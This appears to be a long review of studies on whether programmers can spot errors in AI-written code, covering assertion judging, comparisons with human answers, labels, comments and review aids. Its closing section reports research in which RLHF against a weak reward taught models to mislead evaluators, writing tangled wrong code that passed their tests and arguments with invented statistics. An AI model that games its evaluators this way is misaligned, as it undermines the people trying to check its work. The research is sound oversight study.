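| Kabir and colleagues (Purdue) | 12 programmers | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Correctness, other qualities, preference and source | Researchers checked the AI answers | 35% preferred the AI answer |
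| Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (Virginia Tech) | 30 Java developers | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Correctness, readability, informativeness and preference | Researchers found no answer fundamentally wrong | 68% preferred the AI answer |
| Hu and colleagues | 19 hardware engineers | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.5 | No | Readability, redundancy, padding and coverage | None; accepted answer used as a reference | AI answer more readable for 58.3% of questions |
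| Leinonen and colleagues | 954 first-year students | GPT-3 | Not stated | Ease of understanding, accuracy and length | None | AI explanations rated 4.0 for accuracy, students' 3.78 |
| Liu and colleagues | 44 students in two groups | ChatGPT | No | Helpfulness of the one tool they used | Tests and known bugs in the students' own code | ChatGPT group ahead on two of three types of task |

Programmers preferred the AI answer 35% of the time in the Purdue experiment and 68% of the time in the Virginia Tech experiment, although both experiments were blind and used GPT-3.5. The share of wrong AI answers could explain the difference. The Purdue experiment included AI answers that the researchers had marked as wrong, while the Virginia Tech researchers considered all of theirs basically sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers choose the AI answer 68% of the time when it is right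 and 13% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall preference for AI answers would then be 68% if every AI answer were right and 35% if 60% were wrong, with no change in their ability to judge answers.

The two teams also used different standards for errors. The Purdue team counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any error, while the Virginia Tech team asked whether the answer was fundamentally wrong. An answer with a small mistake in its explanation could therefore count as incorrect at Purdue and sound at Virginia Tech. The Virginia Tech team also used older Java questions that programmers had found useful enough to cite, and GPT-3.5 may have seen many of them in training.

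Whether a question allows ties can change its result. In the Virginia Tech experiment, developers found the AI answer more readable in 54% of comparisons, compared with the 68% who preferred it, but only the readability question allowed ties. Without the ties, the readability figure becomes 67%. The same adjustment raises Hu and colleagues' figure from 58.3% to about 62%, so the two results are fairly close even though only one group saw labels. The labels may have made little difference to readability, but the models, questions and participants also differed, so this comparison can't settle the matter.

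The quality of the human text also varied between studies. Hu and colleagues used answers that had solved somebody's problem, while Leinonen and colleagues used explanations by beginners, which an AI could outdo much more easily. The AI's style varied too. Hasan and colleagues found that GPT-3's answers were 66% shorter than the accepted human ones, whereas the engineers in 2026 complained of padding. People who preferred AI answers could therefore have liked their brevity in one experiment and their detail in another.

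## Experiments on judging whether AI-written code is right

Some experiments leave out the human answer and ask programmers only whether AI output is correct. If they include correct outputs as well as incorrect ones, they can measure both misses and false alarms. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, ran such an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers.

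### Judging one assertion at a time

An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true at that point in a program and stops the program with an error if it isn't. Programmers use assertions to test code, and some researchers have proposed that people could review a short AI-written assertion about what a function should do instead of reading the whole function. This would only work if people can tell right assertions from wrong ones.

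One function in the experiment, called "common", takes two lists and returns the elements that appear in both, sorted and without duplicates. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. The right assertion for this function checks that every element of the result appears in both lists, and that the result is sorted and has no duplicates.

The wrong assertion goes through the first list, keeps every element that also appears in the second, sorts them and checks that they match the result. It has a condition that seems to remove duplicates, but the condition counts copies in the result, not in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion keeps both copies of 1, compares [1] with [1, 1] and stops the program. Neither of the two examples in the function's description has duplicates in the first list, so a participant who tried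 only those would have found nothing wrong. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the right one accepted it.

Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as wrong if it would reject even one valid result. A right assertion can still be incomplete. For example, the assertion for "common" would accept a faulty function that always returned an empty list, because an empty list contains nothing that breaks the rules. Participants therefore rated completeness separately.

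The assertions came from an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them for functions from HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. Kaufman and colleagues chose 26 functions that each had one right and one wrong assertion. They excluded wrong assertions with Python syntax errors, as well as trivial or very long ones, so the remaining errors were mostly plausible. Each participant received ten assertions, balanced between right and wrong, and assumed that the function was correct.

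| Participants' verdict | Right assertions | Wrong assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 73.9% | 51.0% |
| Rejected | 26.1% | 49.0% |

The detection rate was therefore 49.0%, the miss rate 51.0% and the false alarm rate 26.1%. The paper compares the two kinds of assertion with an odds ratio. The odds of a correct judgment are the share of correct judgments divided by the share of mistaken ones:

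odds for right assertions = 73.9 / 26.1 = 2.83

odds for wrong assertions = 49.0 / 51.0 = 0.96

odds ratio = 2.83 / 0.96 = 2.95

The paper gives an odds ratio of 2.94, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Although the odds ratio is nearly 3, participants were about 1.5 times as likely to be correct about a right assertion, since 73.9 / 49.0 is 1.51.

The participants detected 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected only about a quarter of the right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two kinds apart. They also tended to accept assertions, rejecting about 38% when half were wrong. The difference between their accuracy on right assertions (74%) and wrong ones (49%) mostly reflects this tendency. The average of the two figures, about 61%, shows their skill more clearly, since guessing would average 50%.

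Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for this tendency. Programmers may be inclined to trust AI suggestions, or it may be harder to find a fault in a logical statement than to confirm that it is correct. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations or show that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones.

The miss rate was higher than the 39% in the Purdue experiment, but the Purdue programmers could run the code and had a human answer for comparison. With only twelve programmers in that experiment, the difference may also be due to chance.

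### Confidence, time and experience

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The average was between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether the participant had judged it correctly or not. Their confidence was therefore almost useless for telling which judgments were correct.

The time participants took was a little more informative. Those who caught a wrong assertion spent 123.0 seconds on average, while those who missed the error spent 97.1 seconds. For right assertions, the difference was small, with correct judgments taking 103.4 seconds and mistaken ones 108.4. These figures don't show that people would catch more errors if they took longer, because the extra time may be a result of noticing a problem. Someone who suspects an error will probably stop to confirm it.

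Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that general programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of AI tools predicted accuracy. Most participants had between one and ten years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about programmers with longer careers.

Participants had some sense of which assertions were better. They gave correct assertions an average completeness rating of 2.66, compared with 2.35 for incorrect ones. Among the correct assertions, the ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with a separate measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch. The paper takes this as a sign that developers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones. That seems generous, because the correlation is clearly above zero but too weak to be much use in judging a particular assertion.

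The researchers designed the experiment to study comments and noticed the large difference between right and wrong assertions only when they began their analysis. They describe the resulting comparisons, including those of time and experience, as exploratory. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.001), but a new experiment designed to test it would be stronger evidence.

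Results also varied widely between functions. For "match_parens", 82% of participants rejected the wrong assertion but only 18% accepted the right one, the reverse of the usual pattern. Each assertion received only about 14 judgments, so the figures for single functions are rough. The 10% for "common" probably means one person out of ten.

### Comments on the assertions

AI tools often explain their code in comments, which are plain-language notes that the computer ignores. Kaufman and colleagues showed each assertion with one of four kinds of comment or with none.

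| Comment | How it relates to the assertion | Example for the right assertion about "common" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Describes the same conditions | Elements appear in both lists; result is sorted and has no duplicates |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a condition | Does not mention duplicates |
| Over-specified | Adds a condition | Elements must appear exactly once in each list |
| Incorrect | Leaves out some conditions and adds others | Result contains every shared element, with no mention of sorting or duplicates |

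Participants were no more accurate with a comment than without one, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that comments would help. This was true for both right and wrong assertions, and even exact comments made no significant difference. This is surprising because an exact comment on a wrong assertion describes the faulty condition in plain English. Comments also took time to read. Participants spent about 94 seconds on an assertion without a comment and 105 to 115 seconds on one with a comment.

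Under-specified comments seem to have done some harm. Participants' odds of judging the code correctly were 42% lower than with exact comments (p = 0.037). Participants were also more confident with under-specified comments than with no comment (mean 4.25 versus 3.99, p = 0.005). Their accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with none, but the researchers call that comparison anecdotal. The 42% difference in odds is not very secure either, because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for multiple comparisons.

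Surprisingly, a comment with something missing did more damage than one that was plainly incorrect, possibly because people notice a false statement more easily than an omission. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, saw the same pattern when marketing and sales staff reviewed AI data analyses. The staff criticised faulty logic more often than steps the AI had left out.

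Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without AI-written comments. Those who saw comments submitted code closer to the AI's, whatever their level of expertise. This similarity shows how much of the AI's code they adopted, but not whether they could tell if it was right.

### How programmers looked for errors

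To learn how people reached their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five functions. The researchers chose the three functions with the largest differences in accuracy between the right and wrong assertions, and the two with the smallest. All the assertions had exact comments. Eleven of the 50 verdicts were wrong.

In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer first read the description or comment to form an expectation, then read the code to confirm it. Programmers often then compared the description and the assertion one condition at a time. This works well when the assertion is missing a condition. For example, one participant quickly rejected an assertion because it didn't check that the numbers were whole, which the description required. It works less well for "common", where the wrong assertion appears to deal with every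 condition but handles duplicates incorrectly.

A counterexample is better for finding that sort of fault. The programmer thinks of an input for which the function is right but the assertion fails, such as a first list with two copies of 1. Participants used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected the assertion and were confirming it. A programmer who finds nothing suspicious on a first reading may therefore never look for the input that would reveal the error.

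Participants sometimes relied on intuition, saying that an assertion seemed right without working through it. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they did this, and in 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the mistakes, because people probably rely on it when an assertion is hard to follow.

### What these rates would mean in everyday review

Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and a programmer using a good AI tool would probably see a lower share. Suppose that 20% are wrong. This base rate is an assumption, and the experiment does not provide one. Of 1,000 assertions, 200 would be wrong and 800 right. At the rates in the experiment, the programmers would:

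- reject 98 of the wrong assertions (49.0% of 200) and accept 102
- accept 591 of the right assertions (73.9% of 800) and reject 209

They would accept 693 assertions, of which 102 would be wrong, and reject 307, of which 98, or about a third, would be wrong. The review would therefore lower the share of wrong assertions from 20% to 14.7%, but it would also reject 209 correct ones.

Reviewing the 1,000 assertions would also take about 29 hours at the experiment's average times, or 18 minutes for each error caught. The programmers would judge 689 assertions correctly, fewer than the 800 they would get right by accepting every one unread. The review could still be worthwhile if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good assertion, as it might in software that handles payments.

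The table repeats the calculation for two other base rates.

| Assumed share of assertions that are wrong | Share of accepted assertions that are wrong | Share of rejected assertions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 14.7% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 40.8% | 65.2% |

These calculations assume that programmers' detection and false alarm rates stay the same whatever the base rate, which may not be true. Someone who rarely finds an error might check less carefully, which would lower the detection rate, but might also reject fewer good assertions.

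Kaufman and colleagues expect their results to apply to models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they tested people, not models. This is reasonable for general habits, such as leaning towards acceptance, but the detection rate may also depend on the kind of errors a model makes. It could change if newer models make subtler or more obvious mistakes.

### Choosing between right and wrong code

Programmers may do better if they can see a correct solution next to the wrong one. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* with 18 software developers, nearly all of whom had more than two years of programming experience. The researchers put together 660 pairs of short Python solutions, each with one AI-written solution that had failed at least one test and one correct human-written solution. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers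 used the majority verdict.

By this measure, which gave half credit for ties, the developers scored 84.9%. The published margins imply that the majority chose the right code for about 75.5% of the pairs, called 18.8% a tie and chose the wrong code for 5.7%. Excluding ties, the majority was therefore right about 93% of the time.

This is much better than the 49% detection rate for assertions, but the tasks were very different. A majority vote among three developers can be more accurate than a single developer, because two can outvote a third who is wrong. If each developer were right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 84% of the time. Choosing between two solutions is also easier than judging one alone. Under the usual statistical model of such judgments, someone with the rates from the assertion study would pick the right item from a pair about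 67% of the time, and a majority of three such people would be right about 74% of the time.

More time and the chance to test the code could explain much of the remaining difference. The developers spent an average of 6.8 minutes on each pair, about four times as long as participants in the assertion study spent on each assertion. Their notes suggest they found correctness comparatively easy to judge partly because they could test the code by hand. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues also removed comments from the code, partly out of concern that AI-written comments can make faulty code sound right.

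The developers found it harder to judge qualities that a simple test does not reveal. They scored 74.9% at choosing the faster of two correct programs. On 207 pairs in which only one program had a known security flaw, they scored 59.7% and called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. They still reported "high" or "very high" confidence in every judgment. As in the assertion study, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

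*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' choices on a larger scale than earlier work, but without a ground truth for correctness. It analysed which of two AI outputs users chose while programming or chatting. A group of annotators then judged only 30 examples of each type of task. Their majority choice matched the original user's for 83.3% of code completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of edits to existing code. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, because the user might have wanted something the annotators did not know about.

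### Running code and checking tests

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor that makes it easier to check code by running it. The editor displays the values of a program's variables beside each line and updates them as the user types. Without this display, a programmer has to add commands that print the values, run the program and match the output to the code.

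Seventeen participants, mostly students, received two tasks with five AI suggestions each. Eight had the live display and nine did not. The first task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text and, in a tie, return the alphabetically first pair. None of the five suggestions was fully right. The second task was to calculate statistics from a table, and two of the suggestions were right.

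All six failures happened in the group without the display. In the letter task, three participants submitted code that mishandled ties. One never ran it, and the other two ran one suggestion without noticing that two pairs were tied. One of them had trusted a comment that falsely claimed the code resolved ties alphabetically. In the table task, three participants ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. Five of the eight participants with the display noticed the tie by looking at intermediate values.

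On each task, three people without the display failed and nobody with it did, a difference that is not significant with so few people (p = 0.206). Across both tasks, five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with it, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.03. But this second calculation is not in the paper and combines two kinds of failure, accepting wrong code and running out of time, so it is at most a reason to run a larger experiment.

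A programmer can also check what code does on a particular input without running it. For *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built a tool that prompts the programmer about such cases before showing any code.

1. The user describes a function, and the AI model writes several versions of it and several tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every version and looks for a test that about half of the versions pass.
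3. It shows the user this test and asks whether the function should pass it.
4. It discards the versions that conflict with the user's reply, and can repeat the process with another test.

For instance, a user might request a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. The tool would show "aa_bb_cc" and the user would say whether the function should accept it. If the user wants exactly two words, they would say no, and the tool would discard every version of the function that accepts it. If the tool chooses a test that splits the versions evenly, either answer removes about half of them.

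In a study of 15 programmers, those who used this method were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and found the work less demanding. Fakhoury and colleagues also report that the share of problems for which the tool's first suggestion was right rose by an average of about 46 percentage points after up to five questions. But they calculated this with a simulated user who always answered correctly. A real user can approve a wrong test, as the assertion study shows, although a test with one input is probably easier to judge than an assertion that must hold for every input.

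### Warnings, labels and other aids

A much simpler aid is to tell programmers that an AI wrote the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. They told half of the participants where the code came from. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the other group fixed 44.6% (p = 0.0417). Of the 14 uninformed participants, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote the code.

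The informed participants also reported a higher mental workload, which suggests that they put more effort into checking. But every piece of AI code in the experiment contained at least one bug, so extra suspicion had little downside. In normal work, it might also lead programmers to reject or rewrite good code. The experiment measured both detection and fixes, and someone may notice a bug but fail to repair it in the 20 minutes allowed for each project.

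A larger experiment found no similar effect on how programmers rate code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code in late 2025. Each piece came with a randomly assigned note indicating whether its author had used AI. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. The same engineers rated code higher when its supposed author was senior, so labels could affect their ratings.

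The two results do not contradict each other. Researchers had planted bugs in three of the four pieces of code, but Butler and colleagues compared ratings and numbers of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found with each label. The note was also easy to miss, and its author had only used AI as an aid, whereas Tang and colleagues told participants outright that Copilot had written the code. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code, so a label saying that AI was involved may no longer prompt people like them to look more closely.

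A direct warning did not stop people who cannot program from missing serious flaws in AI analyses. Virk and Liu asked ten marketing and sales professionals to review eight AI analyses of sales data, showing them explanations in plain English instead of the code. A highlighted note warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. Every participant still missed some serious flaws. In one task, the AI looked for the best level of spending but considered only levels the company had already tried. No participant pointed this out, although noticing it takes no technical knowledge.

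Virk and Liu then tested two changes to the explanations with 18 more people. Some saw the text divided into clear steps, and the others saw steps with two alternatives added to each. The clearest benefit was for an analysis that tested only one price instead of a range. Five of the 10 people who saw the original text noticed the error, compared with 8 of 9 who saw separate steps and 4 of 9 who saw steps with alternatives. The alternatives seemed to help in some other tasks, but with only nine people in each new group, the differences are uncertain.

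Researchers have also tried highlighting the parts of the code that need attention. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) reports an experiment with 30 programmers. An AI model writes code in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. One method highlighted the tokens to which the model gave a low probability, but this was no better than having no highlights. A likely reason is that a token can be improbable without being wrong, as when a variable could have had any of ten equally good names. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit.

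Explanations are a riskier aid because they can also persuade people to accept a mistake. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. Having people work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer reduced this effect but took more effort. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that software engineers followed an AI reviewer's recommendation most often when it came with a moderate amount of explanation. The experiment did not vary whether the recommendation was right, so following it more often could be good or bad.

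Programmers can also ask a second AI model to check the code, but it too will accept some wrong code and reject some correct code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's models in which the Haiku model, on a high-effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches (proposed changes to a program). In 16 of those reviews it had named the defect but accepted the patch anyway, perhaps because it judged that the defect was outside the task. The models also rejected correct patches 27 times, but in 18 of those cases they had found a real defect that the official fix shared. A programmer who uses such a tool should therefore read the whole review, not just the verdict.

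## Whether presentation sways the judgment

A common explanation for missed errors is that AI answers are so well presented that readers stop checking them. Alternatively, the errors may be hard to find however the answer is written. The evidence ranges from word counts, which involve no readers, to an experiment in which researchers trained a model to win approval and then counted the errors people missed.

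### Differences in wording

Kabir and colleagues compared the wording of ChatGPT's answers and human answers to 2,000 randomly chosen Stack Overflow questions. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program whose dictionary sorts words into categories such as negative emotion ("hurt", "cried") and certainty ("always"). For each category, they averaged the frequencies over each set of answers and calculated the relative difference:

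relative difference = (ChatGPT average − human average) / human average

A large relative difference can come from very few words. If a category made up 2.0% of the words in human answers and 2.4% in ChatGPT's, the relative difference would be +20%, but a 250-word answer would contain only one extra word of that kind.

| Category | ChatGPT compared with human answers |
|---|---|
| Analytical wording | +20.65% |
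| Confident or influential wording ("clout") | +13.01% |
| Words about causes ("because") | +23.94% |
| Tentative words ("perhaps") | −10.23% |
| Certainty words ("always") | −4.23% (not significant) |
| Positive emotion | +2.09% (not significant) |
| Negative emotion | −34.45% |
| Informal language | −53.97% |

It is not entirely clear that ChatGPT sounded more confident. Its answers scored higher on clout and contained fewer tentative words, but did not contain more words expressing certainty. The difference in negative emotion may not matter much to readers, because negative answers were rare from both sources. A separate AI model classified the overall tone of each answer and labeled 2 of ChatGPT's answers and 21 of the human ones as negative. It labeled 85% of ChatGPT's answers and 73% of the human ones as positive.

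Dictionary counts also don't account for context. In programming, to "kill" a process means to stop it, but a dictionary of emotions could count the word as hostile. Some differences in wording are also differences in content. Kabir and colleagues report that human answers more often included warnings about a solution's side effects, and a reader who doesn't see such a warning misses useful information.

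The analysis shows that chatbot and human answers differ in style, but not that style affects readers' judgment. Nobody judged these 2,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers did not grade them for correctness. To show an effect, researchers would need to find that people accept wrong answers more often when the wording is confident than when it is hesitant. The twelve-person experiment could not show this because it included only five wrong AI answers.

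### Reasons that programmers gave

After that experiment, Kabir and colleagues interviewed each participant for about ten minutes. Seven of the twelve said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and insightful and its solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Two said they had trusted wrong answers because ChatGPT imitated human answers so well.

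When the researchers asked participants why they preferred one answer to the other, ten named correctness as the main factor. Eight mentioned qualities such as conciseness and completeness, and six mentioned how informative the answer was. Six mentioned language style, of whom four liked ChatGPT's polite, structured writing and two liked the casual human style. Five mentioned format, such as highlighting and colours, although the researchers had given all the answers the same format.

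The reasons participants gave for missing errors are useful for forming hypotheses but are weak evidence of cause. Participants gave them after learning of their mistakes, when "the explanation was convincing" is a natural thing to say. They may not have been thinking about the explanation when they gave their verdict. People also have a motive to choose a flattering reason.

The interviews also asked participants only to account for the errors they missed, so there is no comparison with the errors they caught. ChatGPT probably wrote just as clearly in the wrong answers that participants rejected. If 90% of missed errors came with a clear explanation, compared with 50% of caught errors, this would suggest that clarity matters, but it would not if both figures were 90%.

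Half the participants blamed a lack of expertise for missing errors. Before seeing the answers, participants had rated their familiarity with each question's topic, and Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between this familiarity and missing an error. The participants rated only 56 pairs of answers, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but the result is a reason not to accept the participants' explanations without other evidence.

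The preference for correctness is also hard to interpret, because a programmer who believes a wrong answer is right can choose it and sincerely cite correctness as the deciding factor. The ten participants who gave this reason may have been misled by style even if they had no interest in it.

### Adding comments to the same code

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing an answer's presentation but not its solution. In August 2025, Figl and colleagues published one in which 91 participants, mostly students and software developers, rated answers on a simulated Stack Overflow page. The experiment used three Python questions, such as how to write a guessing game, each with three answers.

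For each question, the researchers wrote three working solutions that gave the same or very similar results. One had block comments (several lines of explanation above a section of code), one had inline comments (short notes at the end of a line) and one had no comments. The researchers randomly assigned the comment types to the solutions, so differences in code quality should average out. They also randomized the order of the answers. Participants rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

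| Participants | Block comments | Inline comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 with at least two years' programming experience | 5.48 | 5.10 | 4.39 |
| 30 with less experience | 5.60 | 4.70 | 4.07 |

Across both groups, block comments raised the average rating by about 1.2 points and inline comments by about 0.7. The difference between the two was larger among less experienced programmers.

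Two other aspects of presentation had no detectable effect: an answer's position on the page and the display of a score beside it (10 for the first answer, 3 for the second and 0 for the third). Figl and colleagues contrast this with a larger experiment by Van Der Linden and colleagues in 2020, in which scores and similar details did influence which code people chose, whether or not it was secure. They suggest that the results differed because their own participants had only three answers to read and could judge the content directly. If so, such cues may matter more to a programmer skimming a long page.

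Comments clearly had an effect, but not necessarily because they made the answers look more polished. A comment that explains why the code converts a guess to a whole number gives the reader information, so it is reasonable to call that answer more helpful. Because all the code worked, the experiment could not show whether comments would make people more willing to accept a mistake.

According to Li and colleagues, an earlier study by Börstler and Paech indicated that comments made code seem more readable, whatever the quality of the comments. In the assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, comments did not make programmers more accurate. These results suggest that comments can make code more appealing without making people better at judging it, although the experiments used different code and different kinds of comments.

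Some people accept AI code without checking it much, and a clearer or plainer explanation would probably make little difference to those who don't read it. Li and colleagues noticed in small pilot tests that many participants copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the problem, so they made everyone in the main experiment attempt the problem alone before seeing the AI's solution.

### Saying who wrote the answer

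Researchers can also change the source label without changing the content. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code change. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. Only some of the changes were correct.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which labeling code with its supposed author had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted changes. Developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was complex. The experiment could have been too small to detect a small effect of the label, but the results suggest that the difficulty of the code matters more than its supposed author.

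Earlier experiments had found that naming the code's author had some effect. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students reviewed code changes attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted fewer of the changes attributed to the machine, but the difference was small and the machine was an automatic repair tool, not a chatbot. Tang and colleagues found that programmers fixed more bugs when they knew that an AI had written the code, while Butler and colleagues found no effect on ratings among Microsoft engineers. A label may therefore make people search more carefully without changing their verdicts.

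Programmers say that labels matter more than most of these experiments suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes that a reviewer must approve before they become part of a project. About 65% said they initially trust AI-written requests less than human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

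Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were also less willing to accept AI changes than human ones without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automated checks. The gap was largest for changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher.

Both surveys put the question about human code before the one about AI code, which invites people to report a difference. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the second question also referred specifically to additional human explanation, so the researchers treat their results as upper limits on the effect of authorship. Reviewers may really have become more cautious, but the experiment with 385 developers is better evidence of how they treat a particular piece of code.

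A study of people who were not programmers shows how a label might matter. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of online comments about news stories. Each participant rated 32 comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. Everyone in a group saw the same source label or no label, although people had written all the comments with help from AI.

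| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Participants rated sound comments about the same under every label. They rated fallacious comments about the same with an AI label as with no label, but a human label raised the rating by almost a full point. People in the two groups with mainly human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, possibly because they trusted the writer and checked less carefully.

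If programmers behaved the same way, human answers, not AI answers, would benefit from their label. Researchers could also easily miss this effect if they tested only correct answers. But participants in this study judged arguments without outside information, whereas programmers can test code. Singh and colleagues also used incorrect changes and found no comparable effect, so applying these ratings to programmers would be risky.

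### Training a model to win approval

Companies often improve language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, and researchers usually train a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model to raise its predicted scores. If the judges approve some wrong answers, the language model can score better by producing more answers of that kind, even though nobody intended this.

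Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. For the programming part, they first trained a small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, on correct solutions to difficult problems. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a second model, so they needed a substitute for human approval.

In a pilot study, the evaluators usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded their model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

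The researchers then compared the model before and after this training on 250 problems. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct. They could run the program and write tests, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know which version of the model had written it. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests each.

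The share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model's training, but the share that were correct barely increased. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted (which the paper calls the false positive rate) rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students put in no less effort, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 seconds on each from the original.

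Wen and colleagues ran a similar test in which 35 human evaluators judged answers to questions about long passages of text. A model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and each evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on earlier evaluators' judgments of such arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

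| Task | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training | All mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Questions about a text, reward from earlier evaluators | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Questions about a text, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |

The 58.5% rate of mistaken verdicts is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, so the evaluators would have done better to ignore the model's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly ten pages. Evaluators could not read one carefully in three minutes, so they had to rely on the argument more than they might have with more time.

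People seem to have missed errors for different reasons in the two tasks. In the reading task, the trained model wrote more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. This fits the idea that a well-presented answer can mislead people, although invented evidence changes an answer's content as well as its presentation.

In the programming task, the trained model's code was harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and a more tangled structure. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that the students looked for first, and often passed all the tests that the students wrote. In one example, the original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, yet the students mistook only the trained model's program for a correct one. Its errors did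 not show up in the cases they tried, and the code was too messy for them to find the errors by reading.

The programming result is good evidence that training for approval can make errors harder to catch, but not that attractive writing hides them. There are several other reasons for caution.

- The programming reward came from two easy tests, not from people. Training with such a reward will naturally favour programs that handle easy cases, and a developer who used more thorough tests might not get the same result.
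- Only ten students judged the programs. The error rate rose for nine of them, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.
- The models were small, and the evaluators had a time limit and gave only a verdict on whether each output was right. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that more capable evaluators or more detailed feedback could change the results.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that errors became harder to spot because the original training rewarded answers that looked right to a hurried judge, rather than because of additional training in itself.

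### When clear writing helps

Good presentation can also help readers find errors. A clear explanation tells the programmer what the code should do at each step, and mistakes are easier to find in definite claims than in vague ones. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the original model had put the central logic of an incorrect program in a separate function called "check", and the students easily found the error there.

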